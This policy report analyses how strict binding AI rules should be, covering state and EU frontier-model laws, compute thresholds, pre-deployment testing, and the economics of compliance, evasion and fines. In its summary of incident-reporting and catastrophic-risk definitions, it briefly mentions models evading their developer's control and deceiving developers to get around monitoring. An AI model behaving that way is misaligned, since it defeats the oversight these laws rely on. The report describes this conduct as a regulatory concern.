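# How strict to make binding AI rules: compute thresholds, pre-deployment testing and the compliance of firms

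## What binding AI rules demand and who enforces them

A binding AI rule is a legal duty, backed by a penalty or another legal sanction, that a government places on companies that build or supply artificial intelligence. California's rule for developers of the most powerful models took effect in January 2026. The European Union began enforcing its own in August 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Anyone who writes or revises such a rule has to decide its stringency, which covers how many firms it applies to, what they must do and how high the standard is. A more stringent rule does not automatically bring more safety, because firms can respond in ways that take them out of its reach.

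Suppose the law requires firms to test each model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and ten firms each release one model a year with the same expected harm. A modest test, together with the repairs it prompts, would remove 40% of the harm from each release. It is cheap, so all ten firms run it, and total expected harm falls by 40%. The legislature then replaces it with a tougher test that would remove 70%. The new test takes months, and five firms escape it, some by faking results and some by arranging their business so that the duty no longer applies to them. Total expected harm now falls by only 35%. With these invented figures, the tougher test does better only if at least six firms follow it. If the modest test had removed only 20% of the harm, the tougher test would have done better even with five firms escaping it. Rules should therefore be compared by the protection gained,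 which is the reduction in expected harm after firms have responded to the rule.

### The four settings of a rule

A rule-maker controls four settings: coverage, duty, standard and enforcement.

Coverage is who has to obey. A legislature can define it by the model's size, the developer's revenue, the model's demonstrated capabilities, or location. The duty is what a covered firm must do, such as publish a document, report accidents, run tests, let an auditor in or wait for permission. The standard is how well the firm must do it. Two laws might both require a risk assessment before release, but a law that forbids release whenever the estimated risk exceeds a fixed level is much stricter than one that accepts any honest assessment.

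Enforcement is how the authorities find breaches and punish them. It covers who may demand documents or inspect a model, whether employees can report a problem without losing their jobs, and what the penalties for a breach are.

A rule's stringency consists of its coverage, duty and standard. Enforcement changes the expected penalty for breaking the rule, which is the probability of being caught and sanctioned multiplied by the size of the sanction, but not what the rule demands. These categories overlap somewhat, since an outside audit is both a duty for the firm and a way for the state to learn about breaches. Still, a legislature can usually change one without changing the others. New York, for example, adopted California's coverage but cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours.

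### Compliance, evasion and avoidance

A firm complies when it does what the rule requires. Evasion means breaking the rule and hiding the breach, as when a developer runs the required tests, gets an alarming result and leaves it out of its report. Avoidance means that a firm legally arranges its affairs so that the rule applies less or not at all. A developer can avoid a testing duty by keeping its model out of the one country that imposes it, or by making its next model slightly smaller to stay under a size limit. Firms can also break a rule openly, for example by missing a deadline and paying the fine.

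More inspectors and higher fines can reduce evasion, but they do little about avoidance, because a firm that avoids a rule has not broken it. To bring that firm back under the rule, the legislature has to change the rule, usually its coverage.

### Models, training compute and tests

The rules below concern general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer trains it by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the output. The same model may then draft a letter, repair software and answer questions about chemistry. American statutes call this a foundation model. New York's *Responsible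 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines it as a model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks.

A regulator of medical devices can start from what a device is for, but a general-purpose AI model has no single purpose, which makes it hard to define which models a rule should cover. Most lawmakers have settled on using the amount of computation that went into training to pick out the models that worry them.

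Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on legal duties. The American state laws set theirs at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running continuously at full speed would take about 116 days.

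The laws in New York and Illinois count the compute used in the original training run and in whatever the developer does to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The later stages can matter a good deal. Bengio and colleagues found that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

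Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before the developer releases it or uses it internally. To test for a dangerous capability, testers might give the model tasks that someone planning a biological attack would need done, and assess how much its answers would help a novice. To test the safeguards, they try to trick the model into giving help that its developer trained it to refuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

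Under the New York and Illinois statutes, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. A model that a company uses only for its own work is not deployed, and both states cover such internal use in separate provisions.

### The voluntary federal framework

No federal statute in the United States requires developers to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, before release. Instead, there is a voluntary arrangement based on an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses that process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Coverage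 therefore depends only on a model's cyber capabilities, not on the amount of compute used to train it.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer can work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule, but a bill before the House of Representatives would make a government review compulsory, MeriTalk reported in November 2026.

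### Disclosure and incident reporting in three states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a binding law with the same design. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, because developers deploy their models in those states and across the rest of the country. A pending federal bill could change that by moving authority over the field from the states to the federal government.

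The rules cover two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

All three laws target what they call catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Under the New York and Illinois laws, the risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control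 of its developer or user. A model that discriminates against some job applicants can do a great deal of harm without being covered by any of these laws.

A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover, among other things:

- the thresholds at which the developer judges a model dangerous, and the safeguards it then applies
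- its use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- its protection of unreleased model weights against theft
- the risks from its own internal use of its models.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer's report covers little more than contact details, the release date, the intended uses and similar facts. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

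None of the three laws prescribes a particular test or sets a result that would block a release. Each developer writes its own standard and the law requires the developer to follow it, so two developers under the same statute can face quite different standards. In New York and Illinois, a large developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. It also violates the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

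Part of this was already common practice. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, when most risk management was voluntary. But New York's legislature said it acted partly because the information from developers was inconsistent and insufficient. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends requiring disclosure rather than issuing detailed commands, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

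The laws also require frontier developers of any size to report critical safety incidents. The New York and Illinois definitions are narrow in places. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. A model's deception of its developer counts even without injury if the model does it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

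California's version, Senate Bill 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing its predecessor, SB 1047. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the new bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. The law has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and the law bans retaliation against those who report safety risks. The state attorney general enforces the law. California's Department of Technology must review its definitions every year and may recommend changes, so the law's coverage may change.

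New York's RAISE Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) singles out the 72-hour deadline for incident reports as a marked departure. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, a large developer must also submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

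These reports go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the office and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. This registration gives the office no power to approve or reject a model before release. The office can penalise a developer for a missing or false statement, while the attorney general brings cases over the other duties.

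Illinois went further on enforcement. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the yearly independent audit as the only duty that the other two states lack. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer pays a fee that may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no copies.

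The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers the developer's compliance with its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, but the statute does not require the auditor to test the model again.

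In Illinois, the requirements for disclosure statements and whistleblower protection take effect on 1 January 2027, and those for the framework and the audit take effect on 1 January 2028. Only the attorney general can sue over violations of the main duties.

### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on developers than any other in the group does. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them came a year later. A provider is, roughly, the firm that develops a model and puts it on the European market.

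Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information about it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", have further obligations. The Act presumes such a risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and has no revenue tier like the one in the state laws. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control over models, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights. The list is broader than the American definition of catastrophic risk.

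Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The statute itself imposes the duties to test and to reduce risk, whereas in the American states these duties come from a document that the developer writes.

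The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. It can therefore examine the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. A panel of 60 independent experts supports this work. The Office has also opened a complaint form for the public, a secure channel for people who work with providers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. However, the Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to get official approval before a release.

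| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework (Executive Order 14409) | Advanced cyber capability, as the NSA director determines | None; developers may offer the government up to 30 days' early access | None | Order signed 2 June 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish a framework and transparency reports; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
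| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Publish a framework and transparency reports; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney general; state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
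| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | General-purpose model with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

Another large part of the AI Act regulates AI systems by their use. It classes a system as high-risk if, for example, an employer uses it in hiring or a bank uses it to assess credit. Most of the rules for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. These include systems for education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law,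 such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which rest on separate articles of the Act, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the amendment was still under negotiation.

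## How firms decide whether to comply, and why a stricter rule can protect less

A developer that owes one of these duties can comply or risk a penalty. Economists usually predict the choice with a comparison that goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In Becker's account, a person commits an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of the same time and resources. A firm that cares only about money therefore complies when compliance costs less than the expected penalty.

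In *Making Things Stick*, Heyes (1998) writes the condition for compliance as c ≤ πP, where c is the firm's cost of compliance, π is the probability that the authorities detect a breach, and P is the penalty. Suppose a required audit would cost a developer $3 million. If the fine is $10 million and one breach in five leads to a fine, the expected penalty is $2 million and the developer skips the audit. Doubling either the fine or the chance of a fine raises the expected penalty to $4 million, so the developer pays for the audit.

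Compliance costs some firms more than others, so firms whose costs are below the expected penalty comply and the rest do not. Heyes points out that the firms that comply are at least the ones that can do so most cheaply. This is less reassuring if the developers with the costliest tests also have the most dangerous models, which seems quite possible, since a more capable model may need more testing.

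The maximum fine in a statute is a poor guide to the expected penalty, because someone has to find the breach, document it and persuade a court. *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice* (Garvie and Keeler, 1994) models this by making the fine depend on how much the regulator spends on the case and how willing the courts are to support it. Money spent on cases is then not available for inspections.

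In the early 1980s, most American employers had little financial reason to comply with workplace safety rules before an inspector arrived, because the expected penalty was so small. According to *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1986), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) carried out fewer than 70,000 inspections a year, so a typical business could expect less than one visit every two centuries. When inspectors found violations, the average penalty was $57. Penalties totaled about $6 million a year, while estimates of the cost of complying with just the rules proposed between 1975 and 1980 ranged from $100 billion to $500 billion.

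### Tightening a standard when the penalty is fixed

In 1979 Viscusi and another economist, Richard Zeckhauser, examined how strict a standard should be when the agency enforcing it cannot make everyone comply. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, reports that they advised such an agency, in most circumstances, to choose a less stringent standard than it would if it could secure full compliance. Their model used a lump-sum penalty, which is the same for every breach, however large. A firm that cannot quite afford to meet the standard then has no reason to come close. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, describes firms as "jumping" between compliance and non-compliance.

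An invented example shows the jump. Suppose the standard is s units of protection, and each firm either delivers exactly s units or does nothing. Complying costs a firm c × s², so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The value of c is spread evenly across firms from 0 to 1. The expected penalty for any breach is 4.

At a standard of 2, even the firm with the highest costs pays 1 × 2² = 4, which is no more than the expected penalty, so all firms comply and average protection is 2. At a standard of 4, a firm pays 16c, so only firms with c of 0.25 or less comply. A quarter of firms deliver 4 units each and the rest deliver nothing, so average protection is 1, the same as a standard of 1 would achieve.

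The same holds for every standard above 2. The share of firms that comply is 4/s², so average protection is s × 4/s², or 4/s, which falls as the standard rises. If better enforcement doubles the expected penalty to 8, all firms comply up to a standard of √8, or about 2.8, and that becomes the best standard. The increase is less than proportional because costs rise with the square of the standard. To double the best standard from 2 to 4, the authorities would have to quadruple the expected penalty.

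The example so far covers only protection, but a legislature will also care about cost. Suppose the public values each unit of protection at 4. If every firm obeyed whatever the law required, the best standard would be 4, with protection worth 16 on average, a cost of 8 and a surplus of 8. With an expected penalty of only 4, the best standard falls by half to 2, which yields a surplus of 6, while a standard of 4 yields 3.5.

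The result depends on how costs vary across the industry. Suppose half the firms could meet any standard at almost no cost, and the other half had the costs described above. Raising the standard from 2 to 4 would then increase average protection from 2 to 2.5, because the gain from the low-cost firms would outweigh the loss from the others. Tightening lowers protection only when the share of firms that comply shrinks by a larger factor than the standard grows, so doubling the standard lowers it only if compliance drops by more than half. To predict that, a regulator has to know roughly how many firms are close to abandoning compliance, and firms have a strong incentive to exaggerate how close they are.

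Enforcement capacity also varies between governments. Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, assume that stricter laws need more thorough and expensive enforcement, which depends on tax revenue and honest officials. In their model, the best legal standard for a well-meaning government rises with income per head. A state that copies another's AI rule but lacks a comparable enforcement office may therefore get less protection from it than from a milder rule.

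### Penalties that grow with the breach

Jones replied to Viscusi and Zeckhauser that their advice depends on how the penalty varies with the size of the breach. If a larger breach brings a larger fine, a firm that falls short of the standard still saves money by getting closer to it.

Suppose the expected fine in the example is 2 for each unit by which a firm falls short of the standard. At a standard of 2, a firm that does nothing still expects to pay 4. A firm now adds protection until more would cost more per unit than the 2 it saves in expected fines. If a units of protection cost c × a², the firm stops at a = 1/c, or at the standard if it reaches that first.

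A firm with c = 1 therefore delivers 1 unit whether the standard is 2 or 4. A firm with c = 0.5 delivers 2 units in both cases, which meets the first standard but not the second. Firms with lower costs deliver more when the standard rises, and no firm delivers less, so average protection increases from 1.69 to 2.39.

Arguedas (2008), in *To Comply or Not To Comply*, derives the same pattern for pollution. Under a linear fine, which charges the same amount for each unit of excess, a change in the standard does not affect how much a violator pollutes. Under a progressive fine, which charges more for each further unit, a stricter standard makes even violators pollute less because it raises the fine they face on each additional unit. The last row of the table uses a progressive fine equal to the square of the shortfall.

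| Expected penalty in the example | Average protection at a standard of 2 | Average protection at a standard of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for any breach | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 per unit of shortfall | 1.69 | 2.39 |
| 2 per unit of shortfall, but never more than 4 | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| The square of the shortfall | 1.39 | 2.77 |

Part of the improvement comes from heavier fines. At a standard of 4, a firm that does nothing expects to pay 8 under the linear fine, twice the original lump sum. But the shape of the fine also matters, because a lump sum of 8 would produce average protection of only 2 at that standard. At a standard of 2, however, the lump sum does better than either graduated fine. A fixed penalty works well only if it is large enough to keep every firm in compliance.

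The third row is the main concern when a statute caps the total fine. At a standard of 4, a firm's first 2 units of protection do not reduce its fine, because it still owes the maximum. Every firm with c above 0.25 then finds it cheapest to do nothing, and average protection falls back to 1, as with the lump sum. Writing "up to" before the maximum does not solve this if the authorities in practice fine serious breaches at or near the ceiling. The same problem arises if a developer that runs nine of ten required tests expects the same fine as one that runs none.

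Jones reviewed American inspection and penalty policies and found a variety of expected penalties that change with the breach. Jones concluded that, under the environmental statutes of the time, agencies short of resources should compensate by making standards stricter, which is the opposite of Viscusi and Zeckhauser's conclusion. Neilson and Kim, in *A Standard-Setting Agency and Environmental Enforcement*, reach a similar result for an agency that sets both the standard and the enforcement policy. If its budget is small enough, it chooses the strictest possible standard. Setting lax standards when enforcement is weak is therefore decent advice where the penalty is fixed or capped and many firms are close to giving up on compliance, but it is not a general rule.

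A stricter standard can increase pollution even when the fine is proportional to the shortfall, because firms can contest the fine. Heyes's 2000 survey describes a 1989 model by the economist John Kambhu in which a firm can spend money on lawyers to reduce the fine it finally pays. A stricter standard increases the shortfall and thus the potential fine, so the firm spends more on lawyers. Because it then pays a smaller share of any fine, it saves less by polluting less, and its pollution goes up. In Kambhu's model this happens with every violator, but Heyes notes that under other assumptions the legal spending may only weaken the benefit of the stricter standard.

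### Money spent on escaping detection

Firms can also spend money, before anyone accuses them, to reduce their chance of being caught and fined. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, studies offenders who do this. Malik calls it avoidance, but this report counts hiding a breach of AI rules as evasion. Because this spending is a cost and higher fines can encourage it, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

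Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of being fined $40 million for skipping a required test, and could halve that chance by spending $3 million on concealment. The expected fine is $4 million, and concealment would cut that by only $2 million, so the developer does not conceal. If the legislature raises the fine to $100 million, concealment would cut the expected fine by $5 million, and the developer pays for it. Its total expected cost of breaking the law is then $8 million, including $3 million that does nothing for safety, rather than the $10 million the legislature intended. If the developer still skips the test, the authorities are half as likely to find out as they were under the smaller fine.

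Heyes describes how polluters can make violations harder to find. A plant can add clean but redundant sections, so that an inspector who samples a few places is less likely to find the bad one. American inspectors must begin outside the perimeter fence, so a firm can buy surrounding land to keep their instruments at a distance. In a 1993 model, Heyes found that more frequent inspections encourage firms to choose equipment that is hard to inspect, while more thorough inspections encourage the opposite. This favors fewer, more thorough inspections when a regulator's budget is fixed. In an AI company, the equivalent of a clean section might be a tidy set of test records that leaves out the worrying experiments.

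Official figures can overstate compliance because, as Heyes notes, agencies generally class a firm as compliant unless they have shown that it is not. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office estimated that only 3% of the sources that regulators listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

### When the best policy tolerates some breaches

If enforcement is expensive, a regulator may do best by setting a standard that it does not expect firms to meet. Arguedas works out when this is so, using a model with one polluting firm and a regulator that chooses a pollution limit and a probability of inspection. The regulator tries to minimise the total cost of the firm's clean-up, the damage from pollution, the inspections and the collection of fines.

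If the legislature has already set the schedule of fines, tolerating a breach makes sense when inspections are costly compared with collecting fines and the fine starts low but rises steeply with the size of the breach. The regulator can tighten the limit, which makes the firm's breach larger, so that any further increase in it adds more to the fine. This stronger deterrent lets the regulator inspect less often. If fines rise at a constant rate and are costly to collect, this trade-off disappears and the best policy secures full compliance.

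In Arguedas's numerical example, the firm would emit 2 units of pollution without regulation, and clean-up costs plus damage are lowest at 1 unit. The fine is the square of the excess over the limit. Each inspection costs 1, and collecting each unit of fines also costs 1. Under that fine, the policy that costs society least is to set the limit at 0.5 and inspect a quarter of the time. The firm then emits 1.5 and pays a fine of 1 at each inspection. It never complies, so the compliance record alone would make the best available policy look like a failure.

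The conclusion changes when the regulator can also redesign the fine. It could raise the limit to 1.5, the amount the firm already emits, and charge 2 for each unit above it. With the same one-in-four chance of inspection, the firm expects to pay 0.5 for each extra unit of pollution. That equals what it would save on clean-up at that point, so it complies. Pollution and inspections stay the same, but there are no fines to collect. Arguedas shows that a regulator can improve on every policy that tolerates breaches in this way.

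This argument supports setting standards that firms will meet, backed by a fine proportional to the breach, but it assumes a single firm whose costs the regulator knows. Arguedas acknowledges that partial compliance may be best when firms differ, and that tolerating breaches may be best when the legislature has set too strict a standard. Both conditions could easily hold for an agency that enforces a statute against a handful of very different AI developers.

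A regulator can also get a firm to obey one rule by tolerating its breach of another. Heyes reports an example from work with Neil Rickman, in which a firm faces two rules that each cost 15 to obey, and the maximum penalty for breaking either is 10. Even if the regulator catches every breach, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the regulator offers to overlook one breach in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts, because it then pays only 15. But firms that would have obeyed both rules may now obey only one.

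### Why very large fines have limits

All of these difficulties come from an expected penalty that is too small, and a bigger fine would seem to be the cheapest way to raise it. In Becker's model, offenders who are indifferent to risk care only about the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. A government could therefore cut inspections to a tenth, multiply the fine by ten, deter just as many offences and save most of the money it spends on inspectors.

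Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In the model, this is true only of offenders who like taking risks. Those who dislike risk respond more to a heavier fine. This would make huge, rare fines even more attractive, though they face practical obstacles.

One limit on fines is bankruptcy, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm "judgement proof" when a penalty exceeds that limit. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 million and a 2% chance of being caught. If the fine is $1 billion, the developer can lose at most $50 million, so its expected penalty is $1 million rather than the $20 million the fine implies. Raising the fine to $2 billion would not increase the expected penalty. The gap is widest for a small company with a dangerous model, which could do far more damage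 than the company could pay for.

Large companies can create the same gap deliberately. Heyes cites evidence from the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins that American corporations put their most environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. The American AI laws count affiliates' revenue when determining which developers have the heavier duties, which makes those duties harder to escape this way. But a fine on a subsidiary may still be collectable only from the subsidiary's own assets.

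Courts are another obstacle because, as Becker observed, judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high. If a tenfold increase in the fine cuts the conviction rate to a tenth, the expected penalty stays the same. Regulators may hesitate too, since a ruinous fine that falls on one firm in a hundred can look arbitrary.

Enforcers also make mistakes, and Heyes's 1998 article calls the risk of prosecuting the innocent one of the most substantial arguments against setting penalties arbitrarily high. With a fine of $1 billion, a 1% chance of a mistaken finding costs an honest firm an expected $10 million, which may be more than the cost of complying with the rule. Some firms will respond by doing more than the law requires, and others may leave the market. The risk seems greater for AI rules than for a numerical pollution limit, because a duty to assess risks adequately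 leaves much more room for an enforcer and an honest developer to disagree.

Heavy penalties can also discourage firms from reporting their own failures. In Heyes's example, if the fine for an oil spill is too high, a tanker captain may keep quiet and hope that nobody traces the oil, which delays the clean-up. The state AI laws depend on developers to report critical safety incidents, so heavy penalties can have the same effect there. A legislature can reduce this risk by making the penalty for hiding an incident much larger than the penalty for any breach that reporting it would reveal.

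### Motives other than fines

Firms comply with many rules far more often than the expected penalty alone would explain. Heyes describes this puzzle in American environmental enforcement. In Connecticut, the authorities recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, for an average of $221. Firms still appeared to comply most of the time.

Part of the explanation is still financial. The economist Winston Harrington pointed out in 1988 that firms deal with the same regulator year after year. Suppose the regulator lets a first breach pass but moves the firm to a list on which any further breach brings the maximum penalty. A firm on the list can return to the more lenient treatment by complying, so its incentive to comply is greater than the fine alone.

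Reputation adds to that pressure. Writing about workplace safety, Viscusi counts damage to an employer's reputation as part of the penalty, since it can lead workers to leave or demand higher wages. Customers and investors may react too, and some environmental laws make firms publish their performance to encourage this. The frameworks and transparency reports that firms must publish under the American AI laws could have a similar effect, if outsiders can tell a good report from a bad one. An AI company that depends on a few hundred sought-after researchers has particular reason to care what its staff think. But fear of bad publicity can also give a developer more reason to hide a failed test.

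Some firms tell the truth even when nothing forces them to. Heyes notes that when economists estimate how much firms report to regulators, their equations typically predict some honest reporting even with no enforcement. The attitudes of senior managers seem to matter a good deal. Professional norms may matter too, because a safety engineer who regards falsifying a test as a disgrace will not weigh the gain against the fine. Becker allowed for such motives by treating law-abidingness as a separate influence on the number of offences, one that education might strengthen.

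Heyes cites the political scientist John Scholz's argument that people are more likely to comply when those around them do. Both good and bad behaviour can therefore spread. If one leading developer openly ignored a testing duty without consequences, its rivals would question why they should still accept the delay that testing causes.

Firms probably also obey more readily when they think a rule is reasonable, though the evidence is more suggestive than conclusive. OSHA began with more than 4,000 general standards, many of them converted from voluntary guidelines, and was ridiculed for requirements such as portable toilets for cowboys. Viscusi expected managers to resist any policy of this kind, but blamed badly formulated rules for making the controversy worse. AI engineers may react the same way to a test they consider meaningless, and they will know how to pass it without learning anything.

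In the worked example, these motives have the same effect as a larger expected penalty. If the loss of reputation and self-respect from breaking the rule deters a firm as much as an extra penalty of 2, on top of the expected penalty of 4, every firm complies up to a standard of √6, or about 2.4, instead of 2. But the economist Bruno Frey has argued that coercion can crowd out people's willingness to do the right thing voluntarily. If a harsher regime raised the expected penalty from 4 to 5 but destroyed that willingness, the total pressure on each firm would fall from 6 to 5, and the strictest standard that every firm would meet would fall from about 2.4 to 2.2.

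## Evidence from tax, labour and environmental law on stricter rules and enforcement

In the models, a stricter rule can increase or reduce protection, depending on how strongly firms respond. AI rules are too recent to have produced much evidence on this response, but researchers have studied it for decades in tax, labour and environmental law. Few of their studies are true experiments.

### Chinese tariffs and missing imports

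Evasion is hard to measure because firms hide it. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, estimated it from trade statistics. When goods go from Hong Kong to China, Hong Kong records an export and China should record an import of the same value. The importer pays tax on the value recorded in China and so has a reason to understate it. They calculated the gap between the two recorded values for 1,663 products in 1998 and compared it with the tax on each product (tariff plus value-added tax).

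For each extra percentage point of tax, importers declared about 3% less of the value Hong Kong had recorded as exports. The average tax rate was 36%. If importers declare goods worth 100 at that rate, the government collects 36. If the rate rises to 37%, they declare about 97 and the government collects 35.9, slightly less than before, even without any fall in real trade. At a starting rate of 20%, the same response to a one-point increase would raise revenue slightly, from 20 to 20.4.

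Fisman and Wei found that higher tax rates had little effect on evasion when rates were low, increased it markedly above about 34%, and had a weaker effect again at the top. They suggest that evasion has a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only above a certain tax. This resembles the jump from compliance to non-compliance in the models with a lump-sum penalty. But the rise in evasion with the tax rate contradicts another simple model, published by the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki in 1974, in which higher rates reduce evasion if the punishment depends on the amount of tax evaded. Fisman and Wei say that Chinese punishments did depend on that amount.

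Much of the evasion consisted of declaring goods as a similar product with a lower tax. In 1996, the highest and lowest tax rates within narrow categories of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap in the trade figures was 64% larger for the items with the highest rates. After China introduced uniform furniture rates in 1997, that difference shrank to about 3%. A legislature that places heavy obligations on one class of AI model and light ones on a very similar class should expect some firms to relabel their models.

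Importers could also avoid tax legally, because China exempted many goods from tariffs. Where the exemption covered all imports of a product, a higher tax rate had no effect on evasion. Low evasion can therefore mean that firms are avoiding a rule legally, which gives no more protection than evasion does.

The data are noisy because Hong Kong re-exports far more than it makes, and Chinese customs sometimes counted goods from elsewhere as Hong Kong's own. Fisman and Wei argue that this error should not vary with the tax rate, since the same rate applies either way. They also got similar results from changes in tax between 1997 and 1998, when rates fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points. But two earlier studies of American tax returns had reached opposite conclusions about whether higher rates increase evasion, so the 3% figure is best read as a result about Chinese customs in the late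 1990s.

### Underpayment after minimum-wage increases

Employers can respond to a higher minimum wage by not paying it. Clemens and Strain (2022), in *Understanding “Wage Theft”*, measured this underpayment in the United States between 2011 and 2019, using a government household survey. They compared the change in underpayment in states that raised their minimum wage with the change in states that kept the federal minimum of $7.25. After an increase, underpayment grew by 12 to 17 cents on average for every dollar that workers gained.

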